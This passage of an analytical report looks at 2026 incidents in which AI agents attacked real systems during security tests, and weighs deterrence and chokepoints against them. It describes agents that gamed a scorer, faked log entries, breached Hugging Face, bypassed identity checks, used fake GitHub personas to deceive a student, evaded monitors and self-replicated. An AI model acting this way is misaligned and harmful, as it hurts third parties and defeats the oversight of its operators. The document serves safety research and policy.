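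The agents had the flag because ExploitGym's flags follow a formula, which they worked out within hours of starting the board. But they had also read the paper describing the benchmark, which led them to believe that the scorer would check how they got the flag and fail anyone who had not used the named weakness. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this. The agents could have submitted the flag and passed, so the intrusion gained them nothing. OpenAI calls this a "failed metagame".

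These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Hugging Face saw the activity on its own servers, where an agent searching test data for answers looks much the same as one searching it for clues about the scoring. The agents' purpose also changed over time. On 9 July, an agent was still looking for solutions on other companies' services. By the time of the attack, many agents were confident that their tasks had no solution, and they hoped that records of earlier test runs would show what the scorer accepted. METR's explanation is probably the best for the attack itself. One of the busiest coordinators also hoped that Hugging Face's servers controlled the programs it was supposed to attack, so that it could swap in an easier one. It seemed to lose interest when other agents found no such connection.

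Some agents also took risks for the benefit of others. Several that were about to finish left scripts to report on the scorer after their runs ended, when the information could no longer help them. Others tried experiments whose failure would probably ruin their own task. "Recruiter" agents looked for volunteers with little budget left and sometimes pressured them. The threat of a lower score would do little to deter an agent that is prepared to sacrifice its score. The agents acted as a group even though they were working on many different tasks.

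### The penalty the agents expected

The agents expected the scorer to disqualify them for cheating, and this changed how they cheated. They warned newcomers not to look at the flag, in case the scorer found it in their records. At least 20% of the agents whose transcripts METR studied showed clear interest in tampering with those records, and about 7% faked some entries, though METR found only small trials of such tampering.

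In the cases METR saw, the agents aimed to deceive the automated scorer, and OpenAI also found little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers. But one of the agents was dishonest with people, submitting a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description. METR calls this "straightforwardly malicious and deceptive".

This resembles restrictive deterrence, because the expected penalty changed the agents' methods without stopping them. That expectation also made the outcome worse for outsiders. An agent that thought the flag was enough would have submitted it and stopped, spoiling a test result but harming nobody else. Because the agents expected a stricter check, they looked for a way around it, and their search led them to Hugging Face. They had no approved way to report that a task was impossible and still do well. OpenAI says it is expanding training that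 rewards models for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

At least one agent weighed a penalty much as Becker's rule describes. It had proposed the scripts that reported on the scorer, and near the end of its run it was preparing another that would also tamper with the scoring. It estimated that tampering would help only in the less than 5% of cases where the flag was not enough, and that the chance of ruining its own result was perhaps more than 20%. It deleted the script minutes before submitting. The prospect of a loss could therefore influence an agent when it stood to lose the one thing it was working for. But this calculation was about its score, so it is not evidence of how the agent would have reacted to a threat of prosecution or shutdown.

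There is less evidence in the record that the agents feared detection. METR quotes three agents' reactions after Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July, and none of these mentions being caught. One agent saw an error message, guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait. Another told the board that a password had stopped working, and a third considered creating a new one.

### Agents that refused

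Some agents read the board and left. One wrote that the others were breaking into Hugging Face's servers, which it called "clearly unethical," and added, "We won't." Another declined because the attack had nothing to do with its task. A few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. In the refusals that OpenAI quotes, the agents cite ethics or the limits of their task, and none mentions a penalty.

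Few of the board's regular users refused to take part. Of 533 agents active there around the time of the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. METR counted only agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, so the figure excludes any that left soon after seeing it, and the true share of refusals may be higher.

Many of the agents that joined had also recognised that the attack was outside their task or unethical. They thought research into cheating would be useful to everyone on the board, and they tended to help their peers. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions did not cover an outside company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and went ahead. The agents' scruples were sometimes oddly selective. When one proposed politely emailing a dataset's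 owner to ask for access, another objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person).

Most of these agents were instances of the same model, so what each had read by then, or chance, is a more likely reason why one refused and another joined than differences in character. A model's objections can therefore prevent some attacks, but defenders can't rely on these objections when hundreds of instances are running and can persuade one another to drop them.

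### What stopped them and what did not

OpenAI had several chances to intervene earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warning signs. An internal team saw an agent using a message board in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were communicating through the shared server. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

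On 4 July the agents' traffic overwhelmed the server and it went down. The next day, OpenAI's staff found signs that someone had gained administrator rights on it, so they took it offline. They then rebuilt it, which erased the board as a side effect. The leaders handling the incident did not yet know that the board existed or why it mattered.

OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July. The first runs in METR's data start at about 21:00 UTC, and by 17:00 the next day agents were communicating again. The quickest booters took roughly as long to return after the FBI seized their domains, but their operators knew what they had lost and were rebuilding it. The new agents could not read the erased messages, and the one that started the main board did not know that others had started a different board about five hours earlier. However, their model had been trained during the period when agents used such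 boards, and OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded improvised communication. Rebuilding the server erased the agents' notes but did not affect the tendency to create a board, because that was in the model's weights.

Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including all 11 that METR's analysis identified as the attack's most important coordinators. Activity then dropped sharply, partly because the coordinators were gone and partly because nothing the agents found at Hugging Face had helped with the scorer. METR does not know why the agents stopped but thinks an outside process probably ended their runs, so the attack's biggest setback may have been accidental.

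Hugging Face could have responded sooner. Its security system pieced the early signals together into a picture of an attack, but "failed to correctly raise the alert's criticality", according to the company's account, which Lemieux and Abouzeid quote. The staff on call therefore received no alarm. On 13 July, Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents and contacted Modal, a cloud provider, to remove them from a customer's rented machine that they had taken over as a base.

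This ended the intrusion at Hugging Face, but agents kept attacking OpenAI's own systems. By 19 July they had administrator access to a group of research computers. This looks like displacement, though some agents had been attacking OpenAI's systems since 9 July. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access to the package server. Stopping the earlier agents would not have prevented this unless the keys and code had also been removed.

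Neither company knew at first that they were dealing with the same attacker. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible. On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its data was affected. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to the agents' activity on its systems, and it began stopping the tests. On 20 July OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in.

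On 20 July OpenAI also removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that they had used for messages on the shared server. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family and locked the weights. Although it controlled the computers, OpenAI had missed one version that was still running, which it found and shut down on 29 July.

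The shutdown worked because OpenAI controlled the machines the agents ran on. Hugging Face could only block them from its own systems. If the same agents had been running on computers with many different owners, no single organisation could have shut them all down.

### The same test with ordinary safeguards

OpenAI had left out many of the safeguards used in its customers' agents because it wanted to measure the models' full ability to attack software. After the incident, it built a new evaluation to measure how often a model would compromise systems outside an ExploitGym task. Adding the instructions and surrounding software from its products could cut that rate more than a hundredfold. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and because they tested several changes together, they do not show which one mattered. The instructions encourage a model to stay within bounds and avoid harm.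 Like the clear instructions in the shutdown experiments, they worked without increasing the penalty for misbehaviour.

A hundredfold reduction would turn 700 attackers into about seven, if it applied equally to every agent. The risk to a target might not fall as much, because only one of the agents sharing a message board needs to find a way in. The remaining agents might also have persuaded others to help, as the agent that posted "GO" did.

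OpenAI also estimates that its current system for monitoring reasoning traces would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. No such monitor was running on these tests. OpenAI had since used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring, so the estimate may overstate the system's chances of catching an attack that looks different.

### How well theories of crime fit

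Lemieux and Abouzeid compared 11 families of criminological theory with their 18 incidents, which include smaller ones in tests by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. Routine activity theory fits the Hugging Face case well. Under this theory, a crime happens when a likely offender meets a suitable target and no capable guardian is present. Later versions add a "handler", who restrains the offender, and a "place manager", who controls the setting. At OpenAI, no monitor acted as handler, and the shared server let the agents out of the setting. Hugging Face's alarm system was a guardian, but it was not capable enough to stop the agents. Lemieux and Abouzeid expected theories of opportunity to carry over to AI agents, and this case is consistent with that.

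The sociologist Robert Merton's strain theory says that people who are pressed towards a goal but cannot reach it by legitimate means may invent other means. This matches the pattern of impossible tasks followed by cheating, but Lemieux and Abouzeid rate the fit as only partial. To test it properly, researchers would have to compare agents given possible tasks with agents given impossible ones, under the same safeguards. A later version of the theory attributes crime to anger and frustration, and the traces cannot show that the agents had such feelings.

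They conclude that classical deterrence doesn't apply to anything in the record, because it requires an offender who anticipates a sanction. They add that the consequences of the attacks fell on developers, partners and victims rather than on the agents. This is right about legal punishment but too broad for the Hugging Face case, where the agents had something to lose, though only within the test. They expected disqualification and went to great lengths to avoid it, and one gave up a plan because it might prevent it from passing.

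Theories that trace crime to weak self-control also fit these agents badly. They predict impulsive offenders who want quick rewards, but the agents kept up an attack over several days. Lemieux and Abouzeid treat this as a limit on applying such theories to machines, which the theories were never meant to cover. Many booter customers drifted away when their usual site closed, but defenders cannot count on agents like these to lose interest. Persistence does not imply concern for the future, though. The agents could spend days on a problem and still care only about a score that would be settled when their run ended.

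The study cannot show that any of these theories explains what caused the attacks. It includes only misbehaviour that somebody noticed and disclosed, and it has no comparison group of agents that behaved well in similar conditions. For most of the incidents, nobody knows how many runs had no misbehaviour. *Reward hacking*, which means earning a high score in an unintended way, explains much of the Hugging Face case at least as well as strain theory does. The record is also incomplete. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that by late September OpenAI was notifying dozens of third parties and expected its review of agents' logs to take months.

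They also doubt that existing law would have required companies to report most of these incidents. California requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the law defines these incidents narrowly, and on their tentative reading nearly all of the 18 fall outside the definition. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Both laws make the company responsible for reporting, so they could give OpenAI a reason to watch its agents more closely.

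## The Anthropic and UK AI Security Institute test incidents: barriers of money and identity

The agents that attacked Hugging Face started with credentials left exposed online. A criminal without such credentials usually has to open accounts, and providers may ask for a phone number, a payment or proof of identity. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 met checks like these in two tests in 2026. In one, it failed to pay for a phone number but got the account it wanted anyway. In the other, it invented people on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and used them to pressure a real developer.

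### An email address, a phone number and no money

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes attacks on real organisations by three Claude models during security exercises. In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident. Mythos 5's task was to break into a fictional company and retrieve hidden data. According to the prompt, the model was in a simulation without internet access, but Anthropic and its evaluation partner had mistakenly left internet access open. The prompt set no limits on where the model could look, and Anthropic had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks.

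During the exercise, Mythos 5 found instructions for the company's staff to install a Python package that did not exist. It tried to publish a harmful package under that name on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. Registering with PyPI required an email address, and getting one required a phone number. Mythos 5 looked for a free number and then for money to buy one, trying credentials for online payment processors and searching for cryptocurrency, but none of this worked. It then found a free provider of disposable email addresses that PyPI had not blocked, registered, and published the package.

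The checks delayed the model a lot. It settled on its plan within its first 70 actions but did not publish the package until about action 1,400 of 1,881. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but by then 15 systems had installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. One of them leaked its credentials, which Mythos 5 used to get into that company's database.

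### How much the failed payment proves

The payment barrier held, but this was one run, and the model tried only briefly to get money. Some of its attempts could not have worked on a real service. It entered a card number meant for testing at what it called a simulated checkout, and hoped that a cryptocurrency processor might have a button for pretending to pay. An agent that took the payment more seriously, or whose employer had given it a company card, might have bought the number easily. (Paying for computers month after month would be harder.)

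Mythos 5 did use someone else's money during training on a mock website, where it had access to a colleague's credit card. It noted that this might be financial misuse, but paid with the card because it was in a sandbox. So in the PyPI case, the model probably failed to get past the payment barrier because it had no usable card, and it might have paid if it had found one.

It is uncertain whether the model really thought that the internet was simulated. Anthropic said in July that it did, but withdrew the claim in September because the model had explained away so much evidence to the contrary. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the results of the model's actions one at a time, judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the run, the model had judged about 1% to come from real systems. One clue was PyPI's protection against automated sign-ups. The model wrote that this "smells like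 the REAL internet", but one action later it was fairly confident that everything was simulated.

An identity check can therefore both keep an agent out and show it that it has reached a real service. When researchers replayed the run and questioned Mythos 5 at this point, it said it would abort if it met identity checks that looked genuine. In the original run, however, it later faced demands for a phone number and looked for a way around them.

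### False names on GitHub

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes 122 runs in which the institute set seven models to attack two simulated networks. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of these runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). The runs were not independent, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

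AISI deliberately gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and it had asked for the developers' cyber filters to be turned off. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, and in some runs it mistakenly gave them a prompt that made the task look impossible without going out of scope. Some agents given the correct prompt also misbehaved.

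In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent wrongly concluded that infecting an open-source program called myNetwork would help it reach its target. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* attributes the mistake to the developer's email address, which used a domain that the agent had seen inside the test network. The agent opened a GitHub account under a false name and hid malware in a change it proposed to the program.

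Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, spotted the malware and posted a warning. The agent denied it, altered the code to look harmless, and used a second false account to vouch for the first. It planned to post the endorsement a few minutes after its own reply so the two would look independent. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes one of the agent's answers: "I don't think your warning is fair." Demir began to doubt himself when two users contradicted him, but he ran the code in an isolated environment and confirmed that it was malicious. The developer refused the change.

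Demir told Reuters he had assumed he was arguing with a person "because it was clearly lying to me" (carried by NDTV in *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*). AISI is unsure how far the agent understood that the people were real. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic judged the model's behaviour to be severe.

After it was exposed, the agent considered starting again under a new identity, but it had little time to do so. AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

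### What it costs to lose a name

A criminal with a reputation suffers a serious loss when an identity is *burned*, meaning that others have learned to distrust it. LockBit would have had to win the trust of affiliates and victims again under a new name. A burned alias may also lead to the real person behind it. Marc Rogers, a security expert quoted in The Week's *How worried should we be about rogue AI agents?*, thinks the same hacking attempts by humans would bring "clear and vigorous prosecution".

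The GitHub agent's false names had no past and no person behind them, but losing one still set it back. When GitHub suspended an account for hosting malicious code, an agent appealed. The myNetwork agent defended its first account at length before it considered opening another, probably because the proposed change and the argument for it were attached to that account. However, the loss was limited to some work on one task, and a new account could recover part of it.

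Suppose, with invented figures, that reviewers catch 95% of malicious changes and that each failure makes one identity unusable. A criminal who can risk only one identity has a 5% chance of success, while an agent that can create 20 has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). The calculation treats the attempts as independent, so it exaggerates the agent's chances if reviewers warn one another, as Demir did. Even so, a single refusal protects a project less when the attacker can easily return under another identity.

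Defenders can make each new identity slower to obtain. Mythos 5 spent most of its PyPI run getting its first account, so at that rate it could not have obtained 20. A second account would have taken less time, because it had already found an email provider that PyPI accepted. Blocking that provider would have restored some of the delay. Closing an agent's accounts is useful even after the agent has stopped, since later agents may use them. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind.

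Identity checks also help investigators trace an account to someone. Police may be able to arrest a person by tracing a phone number registered to them, but tracing an AI agent leads at best to its operator. This still helps if the operator can switch the agent off but does not know there is a reason to. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed the intrusion.

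### Telling the model that it may not enter

Anthropic tried something like the University of Maryland's warning banner on Claude Opus 4.7, but without the threat of legal sanctions. In the original incident, Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. The model recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, then downloaded users' data and deleted an account. Researchers replayed the run from a point before the attack, changed what the model had just read, and recorded what it did next.

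| What researchers added | Any action against the company | Changing data, bypassing logins or scanning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 21% |
| A record showing an established business | 67% | 17% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| A firmer prohibition in a message from the operator | 0% | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, while the notice prevented most of the attacks. Most of the remaining activity was harmless or nearly so, such as reading public pages. The notice is more useful to a potential victim than the message that stopped the model completely, because a company can put a notice on its own system, but only the operator can send that message.

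Mythos 5 was harder to stop. Researchers inserted a reminder that it was allowed to touch only the systems named in its task. It stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent activity outweighs an earlier instruction. If so, a notice that appears at every step should work better than one shown only on entry, though nobody has tested this on a live system.

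The models also responded differently to being blocked. Anthropic checked how its *auto mode*, a safeguard that blocks individual dangerous actions, would have affected the runs. After a block, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the company and went back to gathering information. Mythos 5 often tried a similar action again, but it did not try anything sophisticated against the safeguard.

Another of the four models, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, accidentally made its target unreachable and recognized that it could not finish. It tried to end the task through a permitted command, but the command was broken. It tried to quit seven more times during the run, and between attempts it broke into a stranger's machine. An internal research model had also lost its target before attacking other systems. In replays where researchers gave it a working way to quit without penalty, it quit every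 time within four turns of losing the target. These replays are direct evidence for the approved exits that Lemieux and Abouzeid recommend, at least for agents that recognize they are stuck.

### Newer models

Anthropic also built a simulated exercise that the models could solve only by going out of scope. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or faking an identity, in 82% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. But the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had rates of 21% and 22%, so Mythos 5 looks like an outlier and the rates did not fall steadily with newer models. The newer models were better than the older ones at staying inside a sandbox. Mythos 5.1 never tried to get out of one, while Opus 4.6 tried in 56% of runs.

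These rates depend on an automated tester that was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The newer models also did serious harm only when they correctly said the environment was fake. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 did worse partly because it left out some training tasks that rewarded models for accepting failure when something legitimately blocked them. If that is correct, the improvement came from what the models had learned to do when stuck, not from a threat.

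### Answers for the operator and answers in private

Punishment can deter only an attacker that cares whether someone is watching. Researchers paused Mythos 5's PyPI run at many points and asked it whether its actions might be causing real harm. It acknowledged the possibility in 13% of answers, and in 27% when they described the question as a private note that operators would not read.

An agent that feared being stopped would plausibly do the same, admitting less to the people who could stop it. But Anthropic calls the effect small and found that other wording changes also shifted the answers. The test measured what the model admitted, not whether it attacked less when it thought someone was watching. When the model admitted some chance of harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, it retracted the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in 7%.

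Monitoring what the model writes may therefore be a poor way to catch it. In the PyPI run, one of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's references to a simulation misled the monitor too. When the model's reasoning was removed, the monitor flagged about half.

### Deterrence or information?

The notice that restrained Opus 4.7 seems to have informed the model more than deterred it. The notice mentioned no penalty, and the model seems to have wrongly believed it had permission. When asked whether it was authorised to access the company's system, it said yes in 75% of answers, but when asked who had authorised it and whether this covered a real company, it always conceded that it had no permission. The notice could still have worked as a deterrent, because a model that has lost reward in training for overstepping might treat "not permitted"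 as a sign that a loss will follow.

To separate the effect of a penalty from the effect of the rule itself, researchers could tell every agent in a sealed test network that a certain server is out of scope, and tell a random half that touching it will also end their run and fail the task. Because both halves would know the rule, any difference between them would come from the penalty. Varying the stated chance of detection would then show whether the agents weigh risk as Becker's rule predicts. The agents would need to disobey sometimes. Opus 4.7 already stopped completely after the operator's message, so a threat couldn't improve its compliance. Mythos 5 would be a better subject three turns after a reminder, when it carried on in 60% of replays.

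Researchers could tell another group of agents that contacting the server tends to crash the session, without mentioning permission. If these agents also stayed away, they would be avoiding a loss, because they had no rule to obey. The researchers would need to count the agents' actions and ignore what the agents say about themselves. They would also need a network convincing enough that the agents take the penalty seriously, because an agent that thinks the server is fake may also dismiss the threat.

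## An AI running on rented or stolen computers: what could be cut off

The agents in the Anthropic and AISI tests ran on computers that their testers supplied. A model outside its developer's control would have to get its own computing power, which no model is known to have done as of October 2026. It would need chips to run on, somewhere to house them and probably a way to pay. Losing any of these would hold the AI back until it found a replacement.

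### Why a large model is hard to house

A language model writes one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time and uses its weights to produce each one. Fetching the weights from a disk each time would be far too slow, so they have to be kept in the fast memory of the chips that do the calculation. Specialised AI chips have much more of this memory than an office computer. Nvidia's H100, a common chip in data centres, has 80 gigabytes (GB).

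*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a medium-sized model that anyone can download. Its weights are 122 billion numbers, called parameters, which take up about 119 GB, roughly one byte each. That is too much for one H100, but two can hold the weights and leave about 41 GB for the text the model is working on. The model uses only about 10 billion parameters for each token, but the selection changes from token to token, so all of them have to stay in memory.

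Two H100s rent for $5 to $8 an hour. Smaller Qwen models, with 27 or 35 billion parameters, fit on a single A100, an older chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour. The monthly figures below assume 730 hours of continuous use.

| Model | Chips | Rent per month |
|---|---|---|
| 27 or 35 billion parameters | 1 A100 | $730–1,460 |
| 122 billion parameters | 2 H100s | $3,650–5,840 |
| 10 trillion parameters (invented example) | 128 H100s | about $234,000–374,000 |

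Developers rarely publish the size of their best models, so the last row only illustrates the scale. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill 125 H100s, and holding them would take 16 servers with eight chips each.

Renting either of the two smaller setups costs little compared with what crime can bring in. Rohlf puts the average ransomware payment in 2024 at about $5 million. That looks too high, because at that average Chainalysis's total for the year would cover fewer than 180 payments. But even a $500,000 ransom would rent two H100s for about seven years. Honest work might also cover the rent. Rohlf notes that a single reward for reporting a software flaw can pay for several months of computing. A small model's main difficulty would be getting a supplier to accept its money.

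Rohlf also points out that an AI would know exactly when its resources would run out, and could make them last longer by running at lower precision, which makes it less accurate. Cutting its income might therefore make the AI less capable before stopping it.

### Rented chips and stolen chips

A cloud company can cut off a customer within minutes once it knows of a reason to, as Modal did when Hugging Face told it about the agents on a customer's machine. The delay comes from discovering the reason, because a customer running a language model all day looks like many others, and a misaligned AI that pays its bills gives the company little reason to investigate.

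A thief doesn't need to pay for computers, but depends on the real owner not noticing. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes a June 2026 case that the security company Sysdig observed. An intruder found a server running Ollama, a program that lets people run language models on their own hardware and requires no password unless the owner adds one. The intruder used the server to power an automated hacking tool still under development. The tool's only targets were practice machines, and Clark leaves open whether its purpose was legitimate, though the intruder had no right to use the server.

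Researchers have counted about 175,000 exposed Ollama servers in more than 130 countries, but most of them may be of little use for running a large model. The tool in Sysdig's case requested several small models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and only one large open-weight model, with 70 billion. It also requested three commercial models that Ollama does not offer. Clark takes this as a sign that the tool's operator had switched from paid services to a free one.

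The person in Sysdig's case sent questions to a model on someone else's computer. An AI that did the same would get help from another model, but it would still need somewhere to run its own weights. To run them on that computer, it would need control of the machine and enough memory. As a fallback, a large model could hand its work to a small one, but the small one might do the work badly or not share the large one's goals.

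Owners can cut off this supply by requiring a password and keeping the server off the public internet. They may be slow to do so, because an owner who has left a server open is probably not watching it either. Victims who pay for each use usually discover the theft from their bill. In 2024 Sysdig estimated that stolen access to a commercial model could cost the account holder up to $46,000 a day. But a company running a model on its own hardware gets no such bill and sees only a busy machine. Business Standard (2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike has found growing theft of companies' AI services.

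### Customer checks and hosts that ignore complaints

Checks on new customers matter most for rented chips, because they determine how quickly an AI that loses one supplier can find another. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identities of their foreign customers, much as banks in most countries must verify theirs. The companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. A year later, the department had not finalized the rule. The reporting requirement would have been less useful against an escaped model than the identity check, because it covered training and the model would mostly need computers to run on. But the identity check would have worked only against customers who presented themselves as foreign.

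Some hosting companies deliberately ignore complaints about their customers, and criminals pay extra for this. Governments can sanction such companies, which makes it illegal for people in the sanctioning countries to do business with them. In February 2025, the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russian company that had rented servers to LockBit affiliates. Sanctions can cut a company like this off from foreign banks and suppliers, but they do not switch off its servers in Russia.

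Hosts of this kind are probably less useful to a large model than to a ransomware gang. A gang's leak site or control panel runs on a cheap computer that the host can replace in a day. A large model might need a server with eight H100s, which costs as much as a house. The host would have to buy it through one of a few suppliers, and if police seized it, both the host and the AI would lose something expensive. The host would lose much less if the model were small enough to run on a single older chip.

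### Payment

The best-known evidence that payment can be a chokepoint comes from spam. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Kirill Levchenko and colleagues traced advertisements for pills, fake watches and pirated software from the email to the sale. They examined every service the sellers needed, including web addresses, hosting, card payments and delivery, and bought some of the goods to see which banks received the money. Three banks handled the payments for 95% of the goods advertised in the spam they studied.

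Spammers' web addresses and servers were spread across many companies and cheap to replace. Getting a new account for card payments took more time and effort, because a bank had to agree to accept the business. Pressure on a few banks could therefore hurt spammers more than closing thousands of websites. Booters similarly lost many customers because of PayPal's action against them.

This finding applies only partly to an AI. Spammers needed banks because ordinary shoppers pay by card. An AI that demanded a ransom in cryptocurrency could avoid taking cards, but it would still need a way to pay for chips. For an AI, the few companies to watch may be those that sell computing power. Mythos 5's failed attempt to buy a phone number shows that a payment barrier can obstruct a buyer without money.

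Stolen computing has its own market, where sellers may also depend on payment companies that can cut them off. Sysdig describes an underground marketplace that resold access to victims' AI services for cryptocurrency and PayPal payments. PayPal could close the sellers' accounts, but it couldn't block the cryptocurrency payments.

*Stablecoins* are cryptocurrency tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. Issuers such as Tether and Circle can freeze them even in wallets that no exchange controls. The freezes in the LockBit case could not reach such wallets.

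A freeze works only if someone connects the wallet to the crime and freezes it before the money is spent. Bitcoin has no issuer who could freeze it. Freezing a wallet also doesn't undo a rental the AI has already paid for, although the cloud company could still cancel it. A freeze would disrupt an AI most if the AI kept most of its money in one place and rented computers by the hour, because it could then soon be unable to pay for them.

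### What models have managed in tests

RepliBench, a benchmark that Sid Black and colleagues at AISI published in 2025, tests the skills a model would need to copy itself and survive. Its 20 task families cover four areas: getting resources, copying weights out of a system, setting them up on a new computer, and staying in operation. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded at least once in ten attempts on more than half of the tasks in 15 of the families.

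Models did well at renting computers from a cloud service and at copying weights out of weakly protected systems. They struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running reliably. No model had to do all the tasks in sequence. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says several of these skills were improving, but only in controlled, simplified environments. According to Air and colleagues, AISI's measure of the ability to self-replicate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but AISI saw no model try to self-replicate unprompted.

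In 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested some of the steps together by telling an agent to break into a second computer and install a working copy of a Qwen model there. Each target had one easily exploited weakness, no defences and suitable chips. The Qwen models copied their own weights. The Claude models could not access their own weights, so they installed the largest Qwen model instead.

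| Attacking model | Gained full control | Copied the weights | Got the copy working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 64% | 19% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 56% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 86% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 97% | 81% |

These rates exclude runs in which the model refused, and the largest Qwen model refused in 77 of 124 runs. Breaking in was often easier than getting the copy to work. Opus 4.5 took control of every target and started the copied model in 26 of 37 runs, but the copy answered requests in only six. Opus 4.6, released three months later, got a working copy in most runs. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen also did better than the older Qwen model with more than four times as many parameters, so the number of chips a model needs is a poor predictor of its ability.

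In another trial, the 27-billion-parameter model copied itself from a machine in Canada to one in the United States, then to Finland and India, with each copy attacking the next machine. The whole chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes. But the researchers had rented all four machines, given three of them security weaknesses, and arranged for each copy to find its next target under the same name. The trial shows that copies can make working copies, though it provides little evidence about whether they could find suitable computers on the internet. Air and colleagues think finding them is probably the main bottleneck.

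Sometimes an agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine. Deleting every running copy of a public model would therefore not eliminate it, because it could be downloaded again. A secret model that escaped would at first have only the copies made during or after its escape, so defenders would have a better chance of finding them all if they acted early.

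These tests have also lost some of their influence on what companies release. Air and colleagues report that early versions of Anthropic's safety policy included autonomous replication among the thresholds for stronger safeguards, but that the 2026 version dropped it. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer delays a release.

### What officials did in an exercise

Cloud companies and payment firms can act against an AI that they recognise, but governments might have to act before anyone knows what they are facing. RAND, an American research organisation, ran an exercise about this in 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour sessions, each with different participants, about 50 in total. Roughly a third were current or former US government officials, and the rest were analysts, mostly from RAND. They played the president's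 most senior security advisers.

At the start of the game, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. A week later in the story, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried it out and were spreading around the world, with unknown motives.

The players' advice depended heavily on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. Because the United States could hardly do both at once, the players asked for a faster way to trace an attack to its source and for a line of communication with China set up in advance.

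They also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But they did not know which systems to switch off first, or whether the government could switch them off without the companies that owned them.

The players in the exercise discussed deterrence mostly as a way to deal with other countries that might take advantage of the crisis. For the AI itself, they wanted ways to counterattack, and they wanted to understand its motives and how to communicate with it. A government would need that understanding before it could make the AI a credible threat or offer.

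The exercise records what experienced people wanted in an invented crisis, but it cannot show that any of it would work. The scenario assumed that the AI had already spread widely, which may have made containment look harder than it would be early on. The difficulty of attribution is realistic, however. OpenAI and Hugging Face took nine days to work out that OpenAI's agents were behind the July 2026 break-in.

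In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found that companies had no agreed threshold for when a loss-of-control incident should count as an emergency. The researchers recommend that governments track computing resources and consider making companies report incidents. They also warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of many resources before anyone notices.

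### Three extreme options

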